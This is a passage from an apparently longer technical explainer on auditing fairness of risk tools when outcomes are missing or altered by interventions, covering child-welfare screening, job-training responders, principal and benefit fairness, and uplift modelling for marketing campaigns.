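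An audit can miss the problem if its labels come from the same incomplete records. Suppose the agency in the example labels people by whether they need treatment again the following year, but has records only of publicly funded treatment. Most of the privately insured people the tool failed to flag will have no recorded need, so the audit will count them as true negatives. The tool's true positive rate will then look much the same in both groups.

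## Child-welfare calls where the decision changes the outcome

A child-welfare agency can keep complete and accurate records and still have the wrong label, because its work changes what happens to families. US child-abuse hotlines receive more than four million calls a year. Screeners decide which calls to investigate, and some counties give them a computer-generated risk score.

Suppose a tool flags 100 families and the agency investigates them all. Without help, 30 would have come to harm, but help prevents 20 of those cases. The records contain only the other 10, so the auditor counts 90 false positives, even though 20 of them were correct flags. The auditor therefore calculates a precision of 0.10 instead of the true 0.30.

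This error can also create a gap between groups. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 families, of whom 200 would come to harm without an investigation. In each group, the tool flags 120 of those 200 and 80 of the other 800. Screeners investigate 90 of the 120 in group A but 30 in group B, and none of the at-risk families the tool missed. If two thirds of these investigations prevent harm, they prevent 60 cases in A and 20 in B.

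| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Real true positive rate | 120 / 200 = 0.60 | 120 / 200 = 0.60 |
| Real false positive rate | 80 / 800 = 0.10 | 80 / 800 = 0.10 |
| Recorded true positive rate | 60 / 140 = 0.43 | 100 / 180 = 0.56 |
| Recorded false positive rate | 140 / 860 = 0.16 | 100 / 820 = 0.12 |

The tool satisfies equalised odds, but in the recorded outcomes it appears to miss more harm and raise more false alarms in group A. The only real difference between the groups is that more families in A got help. A similar gap would appear if screeners investigated both groups equally but the help worked better in one.

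### Error rates without an investigation

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, define the true label as the potential outcome without an intervention. The true positive rate is then the share of families the tool flags among those who would have had the bad outcome if nobody had investigated, and the false positive rate is the share it flags among those who would not have. This label suits child welfare because screeners have to respond when a child seems to be in danger, whether or not they expect the help to work. An agency that wanted to send help where it would make the most difference would need a label that depends on the potential outcomes both with and without an intervention.

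In child welfare, the label is missing for the families the agency investigated, whereas a lender lacks labels for the people it refused. This limits which outcomes an auditor can use. Earlier tools predicted whether the agency would remove the child from the home, but removal can happen only after an investigation, so it can't show what would have happened without one. Coston and colleagues instead used re-referral, another call to the hotline within six months. Re-referral is only a stand-in for harm, since it also depends on who reports whom.

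The simplest audit would use only the families that nobody investigated, because their recorded outcomes show what happens without an investigation. But screeners are more likely to investigate when the alleged abuser has a history of abuse, and a longer history gives the tool more information. The tool's error rates for uninvestigated families could therefore be quite different from its error rates for all families.

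To estimate error rates for everyone, Coston and colleagues make two main assumptions. The first is that the data include everything that affected both the screener's decision and the outcome a family would have had without an investigation. The second is that every kind of family sometimes went without an investigation. They also assume that investigating one family does not affect another's outcome, but they don't need to assume that investigations reduce harm.

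### The doubly robust estimator

The estimator combines two models, and works in four steps:

1. Fit an outcome model to the uninvestigated families, and use it to predict every family's chance of re-referral without an investigation.
2. Fit a decision model that estimates every family's chance of being investigated.
3. Correct the predictions for uninvestigated families, whose outcomes are known. Take the actual outcome minus the prediction, divide by the estimated chance of not being investigated, and add the result to the prediction. Investigated families keep their original prediction.
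4. Within each group, add up these estimated labels for the flagged families and divide by the total for all families. This gives the true positive rate. For the false positive rate, use 1 minus each estimated label.

The division in step 3 is inverse probability weighting, applied to the outcome model's errors instead of to the outcomes themselves.

Suppose 100 families have identical records. Screeners investigate 60 of them, and 12 of the other 40 are re-referred. Under the two assumptions, 30 of the 100 would have been re-referred if screeners had investigated none of them. If the outcome model predicts a rate of only 20%, it predicts 8 re-referrals among the 40, which is 4 too few. Each uninvestigated family represents 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 families, so the correction adds 4 × 2.5 = 10 re-referrals to the model's 20, for a total of 30.

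| Outcome model predicts | Decision model estimates | Estimated re-referrals |
|---|---|---|
| 20% re-referred (wrong) | 60% investigated (right) | 20 + 4 × 2.5 = 30 |
| 30% re-referred (right) | 50% investigated (wrong) | 30 + 0 × 2 = 30 |
| 20% re-referred (wrong) | 50% investigated (wrong) | 20 + 4 × 2 = 28 |

The method is called doubly robust because the estimate is correct if either model is. When both are wrong, their errors multiply. Here the outcome model is 10 families short and the weight is 20% too small, so the estimate is off by 2 families. Because the errors multiply, auditors can use flexible machine-learning models that need a lot of data to become accurate and still get valid confidence intervals. They should fit the models on different families from those they audit.

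### Results from Allegheny County

Coston and colleagues applied the method to more than 30,000 hotline calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The data had over 1,000 variables, including the type of allegation, the screener's ratings of risk and danger, and the family's history with the county. The researchers trained one model on the recorded outcomes of all calls and another on the outcomes of only the calls that nobody investigated.

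The choice of label changed the fairness result. The second model was poorly calibrated by race when judged by recorded outcomes, meaning that the same score corresponded to different re-referral rates for Black and white families. Screeners had investigated Black families more often, which lowered their recorded re-referral rate. When judged by doubly robust estimates of what would have happened without an investigation, the second model was well calibrated for both groups, while the first underestimated the risk for both.

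These results concern calibration, which is closer to predictive parity than to equal opportunity. The researchers did not test methods for equalising error rates on these calls, because base rates and error rates were already similar across races.

As a separate check, they looked at calls that led to a child being placed outside the home. If the county investigated the highest-scoring half of calls, the model trained on all recorded outcomes would include just over half of these cases, and the other model would include 73%. Placement is also a decision by the agency, so this check relies on social workers judging risk well.

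### When equalising recorded error rates makes things worse

Coston and colleagues tested a standard correction for equalised odds on simulated data. The intervention reduced recipients' risk by 90%, but 71% of one group received it, compared with 40% of the other. The correction removed a two-percentage-point gap in recorded error rates. Among people who would have had the bad outcome without the intervention, the average risk score was 0.50 in both groups before the correction. Afterwards, it was 0.42 in the group that had received more help and 0.36 in the other, so the group that had received less help also appeared to need it less.

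They also prove that equal error rates on recorded outcomes generally do not imply equal error rates on the outcomes that would have occurred without an intervention. The two match if several conditions hold, including equal base rates and equal treatment of people with the same risk and the same prediction, or if the differences happen to cancel out. Equal treatment is doubtful in child welfare. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in which giving workers a risk tool reduced racial disparities in investigations of children with low scores. This suggests that workers without the tool had been treating similar children differently.

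Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, give an example about tutoring. Without a tutor, 40% of minority students and 20% of majority students would fail. Schools already tutor 60% of the minority students who need it and 40% of the majority students who do. A new tool has a recorded true positive rate of 0.80 and a recorded false positive rate of 0.10 in both groups. If tutoring always works, the tool identifies only 38% of the minority students who need a tutor and 52% of the majority students who do. A school that followed the tool would tutor fewer of the minority students who need it than before.

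### Equalising error rates on potential outcomes

Mishler and colleagues developed a correction that uses the right label. It randomly changes some of an existing tool's yes-or-no predictions, with a different probability for each combination of group and prediction. The user chooses the largest acceptable gap between groups in each error rate and the weight of a false positive relative to a missed case. A linear programme then uses doubly robust estimates of the error rates to find the four probabilities that minimise the weighted error within those limits.

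They tried it on the COMPAS data, where they treated more than three days in jail after arrest as the intervention and limited both gaps to 0.05.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, before | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| False positive rate, after | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| True positive rate, before | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| True positive rate, after | 0.64 | 0.59 |

The correction reduced the gap in false positive rates from 0.19 to 0.03, and the gap in true positive rates from 0.23 to 0.05. (The paper's table of gaps has these two swapped.) But most of the change came from rating more white defendants high-risk, including many who would not have reoffended. The correction changed 23% of white defendants' low-risk ratings to high-risk, and 9% of Black defendants' high-risk ratings to low-risk. A court would find it hard to justify raising someone's rating at random because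 of their race. The estimates relied on only a few recorded characteristics, such as age and prior crimes, and Mishler and colleagues present them as an illustration.

The method was less useful on the Allegheny County calls. A tool that flagged the riskiest quarter of calls already had similar error rates for Black and white families, with gaps of about 0.02 in false positive rates and 0.09 (±0.08) in true positive rates. When the researchers set the limit at 0.01 and weighted a missed case more than twice as heavily as a false positive, the corrected tool flagged every call. This satisfies equalised odds but doesn't help a screener choose between calls. Many people would consider a missed case of abuse far more than twice as bad as an unnecessary visit, so the problem could easily arise in practice.

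### Calls that screeners always investigate

The second assumption fails for some calls, because screeners must investigate any child in apparent danger. A county cannot collect labels by ignoring some of these calls at random, the way a lender might grant a few random loans. Mishler and colleagues removed the calls with an estimated chance of investigation above 99%, which were about 20% of the total. They found that keeping these calls made little difference, but the estimates for them then depend almost entirely on the outcome model.

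An audit that removes these calls covers only the remaining families. A county that always investigates such calls may not need a score for them, but auditors should not present the resulting error rates as applying to every family.

### What screeners hear on the phone

The first assumption is harder to defend. A caller may sound frightened or describe an injury in detail, and a category such as "physical abuse" records little of that. Coston and colleagues argue that their data capture most of what screeners use, because the data include the allegation type and the screener's own ratings. Many datasets contain less of this information. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) describe callers' statements as a crucial source of information that the algorithm lacks.

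A technical fault in Allegheny County showed that screeners don't simply follow the score. The county introduced its tool in August 2016, but some inputs wrongly appeared as zero, so some families got the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that screeners were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. Screeners may have learned about the risk from the call, but they could also look up the correct records. An auditor could include those records in the data, so the finding is only weak evidence that unrecorded information matters.

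Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. When caseworkers disagreed with a score, they said that the algorithm put too much weight on the past and lacked contextual knowledge. They largely ignored middling scores and were unlikely to change a decision to match the score. Their explanations suggest that contextual knowledge affected their decisions, but don't prove that it predicts harm. The explanations also suggest that equalising a tool's error rates may do little to equalise the decisions people make with it.

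If the missing context predicts harm, the doubly robust estimator fails even when both models fit the records perfectly, just as weighting fails when judges act on facts that the records omit. Among families with identical records, screeners will have investigated the riskier ones, so the estimator will underestimate the risk of the families they investigated. If screeners detect more of this hidden risk among flagged families than among others, the estimated true positive rate will be too low. If this difference is larger in one group than in another, the audit will report a false gap between the groups or miss a real one.

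### Using agreement among screeners as a label

When screeners almost always make the same decision about a type of call, their agreement may be evidence about the unobserved outcome. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, trained a model to predict out-of-home placement, which is unknown for dismissed calls. If a dismissed call had an estimated chance of investigation below 5%, they assumed that the child would not have been placed. This assumption made little difference to the real Allegheny data, because few dismissals were that predictable.

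The 2021 study by De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues extended the idea to calls that nearly everyone investigates. Only one screener handles each call, so the researchers had to infer agreement:

1. They trained a model to predict the screener's decision from the records, and kept the calls where it was at least 95% sure of the decision that the screener actually made.
2. They estimated how much each prediction would change if one screener's past decisions counted slightly more. If it depended heavily on one or a few people, they dropped the call. This matters because someone who works weekends may be the only person who sees a certain kind of call.
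3. They used the screeners' decision as the label for the remaining calls, and the recorded outcome for all others.

They tested this on 46,544 calls. A model trained only on placements gave low priority to many calls where investigators later offered the family services or found the allegations to be true. Adding labels based on agreement improved precision for both kinds of case, and the model still predicted placement about as well. The share of calls involving a Black child in the highest-scoring quarter barely changed, from 48.8% with the original labels to 50.0% with the new ones.

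Agreement among experts is useful only if they are right. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated 20 hospital staff deciding which emergency patients needed priority, and measured the model's accuracy by AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Training on recorded outcomes alone gave an AUC of about 0.80. When half the staff turned away every woman, training on their agreement as well raised the AUC to 0.82, because the other half's disagreement kept the model from learning the bias. When all 20 turned away every woman, the AUC fell to 0.60, because the model learned their shared bias.

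An auditor could use screeners' agreement to fill in labels for the calls they always investigate, but the label would mean "needs an investigation" for some families and "would be re-referred" for others. The filled-in labels would also be useless for auditing the screeners on those calls, since filling them in this way assumes the screeners were right.

### Using a tool in a different population

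When a county adopts a tool from elsewhere, its families may differ from those in the original data. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, extend the doubly robust estimator to this situation. They give more weight to labelled people whose type is more common in the new population. If a type makes up 10% of the old population and 30% of the new one, and a quarter of these people have labels, each labelled person gets a weight of 3 × 4 = 12. As before, the weights apply only to the outcome model's errors.

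The method needs records from the new population but no labels. It assumes that people with the same records have the same risk in both populations, and that the old population includes enough people of every type found in the new one. In child welfare, the first assumption would fail if, for example, people in one county were quicker to call the hotline.

Ulichney and Coston tested the method on intensive-care records, training models at one US hospital and estimating their error at three others with different patients. With real patients but simulated outcomes, their method had the least bias at all three. In an experiment with real outcomes, the label was whether a blood marker linked to heart problems was high, which is known only if a doctor ordered the blood test. At two of the hospitals, a method that corrected only for missing labels gave a much lower error estimate than theirs did,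 so it could have made the model look safer than it was.

Ulichney and Coston estimated average error rather than fairness gaps, but an auditor could adapt their method to estimate the numerator and denominator of each group's true positive rate. The records would still need to contain everything relevant. When Ulichney and Coston added a hidden variable that affected both the outcome and whether it was recorded, every method they tested became biased, including their own.

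## Job training and who would benefit from it

An employment agency with limited training places may want to give them to responders, the people who would find work with training but not without it. Equal opportunity would then require the agency to pick the same share of responders in every group. Whether someone is a responder depends on both potential outcomes, with and without training, and only one can be observed. The label is therefore missing for everyone, even in a randomised trial, whereas child welfare records include the true label for families that nobody investigated.

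In *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions*, Kallus and Zhou (2019) worked out what an auditor can still learn from a trial and tried their method on data about French job-seekers.

### Four types of job-seeker

| Type | With training | Without training |
|---|---|---|
| Responder | Finds work | Does not |
| Anti-responder | Does not | Finds work |
| Always employed | Finds work | Finds work |
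| Never employed | Does not | Does not |

An anti-responder might be someone who stops applying for jobs during the course and misses one they would have got.

The true positive rate is now the share of responders who get a place, and the false positive rate is the share of everyone else who gets one. The false positive rate counts all of these mistakes equally, so a place that keeps an anti-responder from getting a job counts the same as a place given to someone who would have found work anyway.

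### What a randomised trial leaves open

Suppose that in a trial, 50% of people with training find work, compared with 40% without it. Training therefore raises employment by 10 percentage points on average, but this doesn't mean that 10% of people are responders. All three columns below, which show the number of people out of every 100, would produce these results.

| | No one harmed | Some harmed | As many harmed as possible |
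|---|---|---|---|
| Responders | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Anti-responders | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Always employed | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Never employed | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Find work with training | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Find work without training | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The trial shows only that responders outnumber anti-responders by 10. Responders could make up anywhere from 10% to 50% of people.

Kallus and Zhou prove that the error rates are not identified either. Suppose an agency's rule would select half of a group, and the trial finds employment rates of 50% with training and 40% without it, both among the people the rule selects and among those it rejects. If 50% of the selected and 10% of the rejected are responders, the true positive rate is 50 / 60, or 0.83. If those percentages are swapped, the rate is 0.17. The gap between two such groups could therefore be anywhere from −0.67 to 0.67. As with the welfare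 office, more data of the same kind would not narrow this range.

Better records can narrow this range. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) derives the tightest possible bounds on the share of people harmed, given the information recorded about each person. Suppose the records divide job-seekers into two equal halves. In the first, 90% find work with training and 70% without. In the second, 10% find work either way. The overall rates are still 50% with training and 40% without. But only 10% of the first half fail to find work with training, so at most 10% of that half can be anti-responders. In the second half, only 10% find work without training, so again at most 10% can be anti-responders. Responders must then make up between 10% and 20% of all job-seekers. The range shrinks to a single figure only if the records perfectly predict one of each person's two outcomes.

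### If training never harms anyone

Kallus and Zhou get an exact answer by assuming that there are no anti-responders, which economists call monotone treatment response. The average effect of training on any set of people is then the share of them who are responders.

Suppose the agency selects 500 of the 1,000 people in a group. Training would raise employment by 20 percentage points among those selected and 5 points among the rest. There are then 100 responders among the selected and 25 among the rest, so the true positive rate is 100 / 125 = 0.80. Of the 875 people who are not responders, 400 got a place, a false positive rate of 0.46. In general,

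true positive rate = share selected × average effect among the selected / average effect in the whole group

Put another way, training everyone would get 125 more people into work, and training only the selected half achieves 80% of that gain.

The auditor can apply the formula without identifying individual responders. The auditor runs the agency's rule on the trial participants and divides each group into those the rule would select and those it would reject. The effect in each part is the employment rate of trained participants minus that of untrained participants. Without a trial, the auditor also has to assume, as in child welfare, that the records include everything relevant.

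Kallus and Zhou think the no-harm assumption is reasonable for many programmes that offer people something extra. A trial can disprove the assumption but can't prove it. If training lowers average employment in some subgroup, it must have harmed someone there, but an average gain is compatible with a lot of harm or none, as the three columns above show.

### Allowing for some harm

An auditor who doubts the assumption can set a limit on the share of people harmed in any subgroup with the same records. Suppose the limit is 5%. If training harms 5% of the selected people, 25% of them must be responders for the average gain to be 20 points. The same 1,000 people could then look like this:

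| Whom training harms | Responders selected | Responders rejected | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one | 100 | 25 | 0.80 |
| 5% of the selected | 125 | 25 | 0.83 |
| 5% of the rejected | 100 | 50 | 0.67 |
| 5% of everyone | 125 | 50 | 0.71 |

The true positive rate is therefore between 0.67 and 0.83. The false positive rate has a much narrower range, 0.44 to 0.47, because there are so many non-responders that moving 25 of them hardly changes the rate.

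Suppose the agency also selects half of a second group, where the average effect is 15 points among the selected and 10 points among the rest. If training harms no one, this group's true positive rate is 0.60, 0.20 lower than the first group's. With the 5% limit, the second group's rate is between 0.50 and 0.67, and the gap could be anywhere from 0 to 0.33. An auditor who is confident that training harms fewer than 5% of people in every subgroup can therefore conclude that the agency favours responders in the first group. With a higher limit, either group could have the higher true positive rate.

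### The French trial

The trial randomly assigned job-seekers to standard services, a programme run by the public employment service or a similar programme run by private contractors. Kallus and Zhou compared the public programme with standard services, using data on about 7,950 people, including 3,385 in the programme. They describe the programme as job training, although Kallus's later paper calls it counselling. On average, it raised the share of people who found work by 2.3 percentage points.

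They simulated a rule that gives places to the people with the largest predicted effects. The predictions came from a causal forest, a machine-learning model that estimates how an effect varies with people's characteristics. They fitted the forest to half the data, audited the rule on the other half at every possible cut-off, and averaged the results over 50 random splits.

True positive rates differed little or not at all by nationality or sex. By age, they differed by as much as 0.1, with responders aged 26 or over less likely to get a place than younger ones. The rule was also clearly more likely to rank a young non-responder above an older responder than to rank an older non-responder above a young responder. False positive rates may have differed by nationality, sex and age. For example, male non-responders had a higher chance of a place than female non-responders.

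Kallus and Zhou do not list age, nationality or sex among the rule's inputs, but the gap still appeared. The inputs they list include years of experience, previous salary and the time of the first spell of unemployment, all of which tend to vary with age.

The bounds on true positive rates were wide because the programme's effect was small. Suppose the effect is 3.5 points among the selected half of a group and 1.1 points among the rest, which averages 2.3. If the programme harms no one, the true positive rate is 0.76. If it could harm up to 5% of each subgroup, the rate could be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.89, compared with 0.67 to 0.83 in the earlier example. Both examples cap harm at 5%, but here that is more than twice the average effect, so the number of responders depends mostly on how many people the programme harmed.

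A small effect is also hard to measure. In a trial of this size, chance alone could easily move the overall estimate by a percentage point, and the estimates for subgroups are even noisier. Averaging over 50 splits reduces the noise from how the researchers divided the data, but not the noise from having only one trial. They also ignored that the chance of assignment to the programme differed between regions, which could distort the estimated effects if job prospects also differed by region.

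The strict no-harm assumption appears to be false for this programme. Kallus reanalysed the trial in 2022 using more of the recorded characteristics, and his lower bound on the share of people harmed by the public programme was above zero, as was the lower end of its confidence interval. People count as harmed if they would have found work within six months with standard services but not with the programme. The bounds that allow for some harm are therefore more credible than the single figures.

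### Offers and take-up

The French analysis counted people as trained if the trial assigned them to the programme, whether or not they took part. A responder is therefore someone who would find work if offered a place but not otherwise. This definition can hide barriers to taking part.

Suppose 100 people in each of two groups would find work if they completed the course and not otherwise. In group A, 80 of them would accept an offer. In group B, only 50 would, because the others have no childcare. If the true label is whether an offer would lead to work, an agency that offers places to only these 80 and 50 people has a true positive rate of 1 in both groups. Yet 50 people in group B miss out on a course that would have got them a job, compared with 20 in group A.

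Zhou (2023), in *Optimal and Fair Encouragement Policy Evaluation and Learning*, proposes limiting the gap in take-up instead. This is demographic parity applied to participation, so it needs no responder labels. If 80% of group A and 50% of group B accept an offer, the agency would have to offer the course to 50% of A and 80% of B for 40% of each group to take it. The method assumes that people will respond to future offers as they did to past ones.

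### Do responders have a special claim?

Comparing true positive rates makes sense as a test of fairness if responders are the people with a claim to a place in the programme. Kallus and Zhou draw on Matthew Adler's theory of fair distribution, in which a person has a claim to a programme if it would make them better off. On this view, a responder who is denied a place has a complaint against the agency, while someone who would have found work anyway does not.

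But discrimination can affect who counts as a responder. Suppose training would give 100 people in each group the skills for a job, but employers would turn away half of those in group B because of their race. Group A then has 100 responders and group B has 50. An agency that trains 80% of the responders in each group, 80 in A and 40 in B, satisfies equal opportunity, although group B has half as many trained responders because of the employers' prejudice. Kallus and Zhou find it less troubling when training helps one group less because its members prefer occupations in which job-search help matters little. The effects estimated from a trial would look the same in both cases.

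The people who benefit most may not be those in greatest need. Kallus and Zhou mention a trial of an intensive anti-poverty programme in which the poorest participants seemed to gain least. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off might help them anyway. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* accepts that there can be strong moral reasons to target need, and adds the practical reason that need is easier to estimate, because it requires predicting only what happens without the programme. But it also points out that helping the people who benefit most from employment services uses resources efficiently and could allow an agency to help more people.

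The choice matters less if the neediest people also benefit most, but they may not. Using data from a US job-training programme, *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* (2026) estimated that most people gained nothing, and found that gains were only weakly related to predicted earnings without training. An agency would therefore select a very different group if it chose the people with the lowest predicted earnings rather than those with the largest predicted gains.

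People whom the course would not help find work may still value it for other reasons, such as personal development. If so, a gap in false positive rates means that the agency gives one group more of a benefit that its own goal does not justify, using places that could have gone to responders.

Another option is to ignore response types and look at how places or outcomes are distributed. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025), which studies how Swiss job-seekers are assigned to programmes, distinguishes fairness in who gets a programme from fairness in the outcomes that follow. An agency often can't achieve both. If group A has a higher employment rate than group B both with and without training, giving both groups the same chance of a place will leave A's rate higher. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) shows that both kinds of fairness are possible only if the gap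 between groups closes or reverses when people get the programme.

### Principal fairness

Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, extend the comparison from responders to all four types. A decision satisfies principal fairness if, within each type, people in different groups have the same chance of a yes. The name comes from "principal strata", the statistical term for the types. Their example is about bail:

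| If released or detained, the person would | Group A detained | Group B detained |
|---|---|---|
| Offend either way | 120 of 150 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Offend only if released | 70 of 140 (50%) | 80 of 160 (50%) |
| Offend only if detained | 30 of 60 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Not offend either way | 30 of 150 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |

The judge's decisions satisfy principal fairness but show gaps on other metrics. Among everyone who would offend if released, the judge detains 66% of group A and 62% of group B, so the decisions fail the test that Coston and colleagues used for child welfare. If the label is "would offend only if released", the true positive rates are equal, but the false positive rates are 50% for group A and 41% for group B. Both gaps appear because the mix of types differs between the groups. When the mix is the same in every group, principal fairness implies demographic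 parity, equalised odds and predictive parity.

Principal fairness is harder to measure than these other metrics because it requires knowing each type's share. Imai and Jiang use a no-harm assumption, here that detention never causes someone to offend, and also assume that the records are complete. They can then estimate the detention rate for people who would offend only if released:

(offending rate if everyone were released − actual rate) / (offending rate if everyone were released − rate if everyone were detained)

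This is the share of preventable offending that the judge prevented, and it has the same form as the true positive rate for training. The bail example violates the assumption because it includes 100 people who would offend only if detained.

*Do Test Scores Help Teachers Give Better Track Advice to Students?* (Ichino, Mealli and Viviens, 2025) applies principal fairness to Dutch schools. Primary school teachers recommend a secondary school track for each pupil before a national test. If a pupil's score reaches a cut-off, the teacher must consider recommending a higher track but does not have to recommend one. The study compares pupils at the cut-off with those one point below, who should be very similar. The responders here are the pupils who would graduate from the higher track if their teacher recommended it, but not otherwise.

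Letting teachers upgrade their advice after seeing the scores raised the share of these pupils recommended for the higher track by at least 6 percentage points. It also helped immigrant pupils and those from poorer families, who had been less likely than other pupils of the same type to get the higher recommendation. But the share also rose by at least 7 points among pupils who would finish in the lower track whatever the advice. Ichino and colleagues conclude that the upgrades are worthwhile unless one gives unreasonable weight to the downsides of changing tracks. The results apply directly only to pupils near a cut-off, and they depend on assumptions about how the advice affects graduation, though alternative assumptions gave similar results.

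### Comparing people with the same expected benefit

In *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control*, Plecko and Bareinboim (2023) object that principal fairness depends on facts that nobody could have known when making the decision. In their example, surgeons know how severe each patient's cancer is. Surgery saves a larger share of severe cases, and the same share of men and women at each level of severity. The surgeons operate on everyone above a fixed severity. Because the men tend to be more severely ill, of the patients whom surgery would save, the surgeons treat 7/8 of the men but only half of the women. This violates principal fairness, even though patients with the same chance of benefiting always get the same decision.

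Plecko and Bareinboim propose benefit fairness, which requires that people with the same expected benefit have the same chance of treatment, whatever their group. The expected benefit is the average effect among people with the same records, so a trial can identify it without a no-harm assumption. A rule that helps everyone above some level of expected benefit satisfies benefit fairness. If there aren't enough places for everyone at exactly that level, the agency can hold a lottery with equal odds for each group. No other rule with the same number of places would do more good on average.

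They also used benefit fairness to audit real decisions about mechanical ventilation for 50,827 intensive-care patients in Boston. Doctors ventilated 10.6% of them. The researchers sorted patients into ten bands by estimated benefit, and in every band women were less likely than men to get a ventilator. This could indicate bias, or the doctors may have known something about the patients' condition that the analysis left out.

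Zhou similarly objects to metrics based on hidden types because an agency can't act on a type it can't see, but it can rank people by expected benefit. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) later used benefit fairness in a study of long-term fairness, defining the benefit as the improvement in a person's qualifications.

However, a policy can satisfy benefit fairness and still exclude many responders in one group if the agency's records are less informative about that group. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, including 100 responders, and training harms no one. In group A, the agency can use its records to identify 200 people with an expected benefit of 0.40, and the other 800 have an expected benefit of 0.025. In group B, the records don't help distinguish responders from others, so everyone has an expected benefit of 0.10. If the agency trains everyone above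 0.20, it will train 200 people in A and nobody in B. This policy satisfies benefit fairness, but its true positive rate is 0.80 in A and 0 in B.

Kallus and Zhou consider this kind of gap troubling because the agency usually decides what information to collect. In this example, the agency could remedy the gap by finding out more about the people in group B, perhaps by interviewing them. An audit that compared only people with the same expected benefit would not reveal the need for this.

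## Marketing contact and labels made by the model

Companies that send coupons face the same missing label as an agency offering job training. They call responders "persuadables", anti-responders "do-not-disturbs", people who buy either way "sure things", and people who never buy "lost causes".

Companies look for persuadables with uplift modelling, which *Evaluating Uplift Modeling under Structural Biases* (2026) defines as estimating the difference between a customer's outcomes with and without contact. In the simplest version, the company trains one model on past customers it contacted and another on customers it did not. If the models predict that a new customer has a 0.50 chance of buying with contact and a 0.35 chance without, the predicted uplift is 0.15. The company ranks everyone by predicted uplift and contacts as many people from the top as its budget allows. A customer with predictions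 of 0.95 and 0.93 ranks near the bottom, because a coupon would change very little.

*LCM-Promo* (2026) describes one such model, which chooses promotions for lapsed customers of the delivery company iFood. In a live test, it raised conversions by 1% and cut promotion costs by 6% compared with the previous method. iFood then used it for all lapsed customers.

### How the surrogate labels work

Kadıoğlu and Michalský, who work at Fidelity Investments, proposed a way to audit these campaigns in 2021 and extended it in 2024. They use the uplift model itself to fill in the missing labels, which they call surrogate ground truth:

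1. Before the campaign, rank customers by predicted uplift and contact the top share, such as 10%.
2. Afterwards, record whether each customer bought.
3. For each contacted customer, take the actual result (1 or 0) and subtract the predicted chance of buying without contact. For everyone else, take the predicted chance of buying with contact and subtract the actual result.
4. Rank everyone again by this surrogate uplift, and label the same top share 1, meaning "should have been contacted".
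5. Compare these labels with the original decisions to get each group's true and false positive rates.

This invented example has two pairs of customers with the same predictions but different results.

| Customer | Predicted chance if contacted | Predicted chance if not | Surrogate uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacted, bought | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1 − 0.40 = 0.60 |
| Contacted, did not buy | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0 − 0.40 = −0.40 |
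| Not contacted, did not buy | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 − 0 = 0.50 |
| Not contacted, bought | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 − 1 = −0.50 |

If the cutoff for the top share is a surrogate uplift of 0.45, the contacted buyer gets a label of 1 and counts as a true positive. The uncontacted non-buyer also gets a label of 1 and counts as a false negative.

The other two customers get a 0, which is correct whatever the model predicted, because someone who doesn't buy after contact can't be a persuadable, and neither can someone who buys without it. The first and third customers are harder to label. A contacted buyer may be a persuadable or a sure thing, and an uncontacted non-buyer may be a persuadable or a lost cause, with only the model's prediction to distinguish them.

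The number of positive labels is also fixed in advance. A company that contacts 10% of its customers will label 10% of them 1, whether 3% or 30% are persuadable. A label of 1 therefore means that a customer is among the best 10% to contact, not that the customer is a responder.

### The Starbucks test

Kadıoğlu and Michalský tried the method on a Starbucks dataset with 17,000 customers and ten campaigns, such as discounts and buy-one-get-one-free offers. They describe it as a real-world campaign, but Lee (2019) writes in *Implementing a Profitable Promotional Strategy for Starbucks with Machine Learning (Part 1)* that Starbucks supplied simulated data for an online course.

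They chose this dataset because it records each customer's spending both with and without an offer in the same month. They treated these as the customer's two potential outcomes, scaled the profits to 30 days, and worked out an ideal policy that makes the most profitable choice for each customer. This table shows the profit when 10% of customers receive offers, in the campaigns where the surrogate labels did best and worst.

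| Policy | Campaign 1 | Campaign 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No offers | $7,581 | $8,662 |
| Offers to everyone | $523 | $2,745 |
| Offers to the uplift model's top 10% | $6,847 | $8,697 |
| Offers to those with a surrogate label of 1 | $7,778 | $9,077 |
| Ideal policy | $7,942 | $11,126 |
| Share of the gap closed by the surrogate labels | 85% | 16% |

On average across the ten campaigns, the surrogate labels closed 44% of the gap in profit between the uplift model and the ideal policy. The average was 26% when offers went to 5% of customers and 65% when they went to 20%.

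The ideal policy is doubtful because the two outcomes come from different days. A customer who buys coffee during an offer and none the following week may have responded to the offer, or may have been on holiday that second week. There may also be an error in the dates. Lee says that the time field is in hours but treats each unit as a day when building the months. Kadıoğlu and Michalský cite Lee's articles for the dataset and describe a similar span of 20 months. If the field is in hours, those 20 months are actually 25 days, and a seven-day offer is treated as expiring after seven hours, so many purchases made with an offer would count as purchases without one.

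### Why recovered profit says little about fairness

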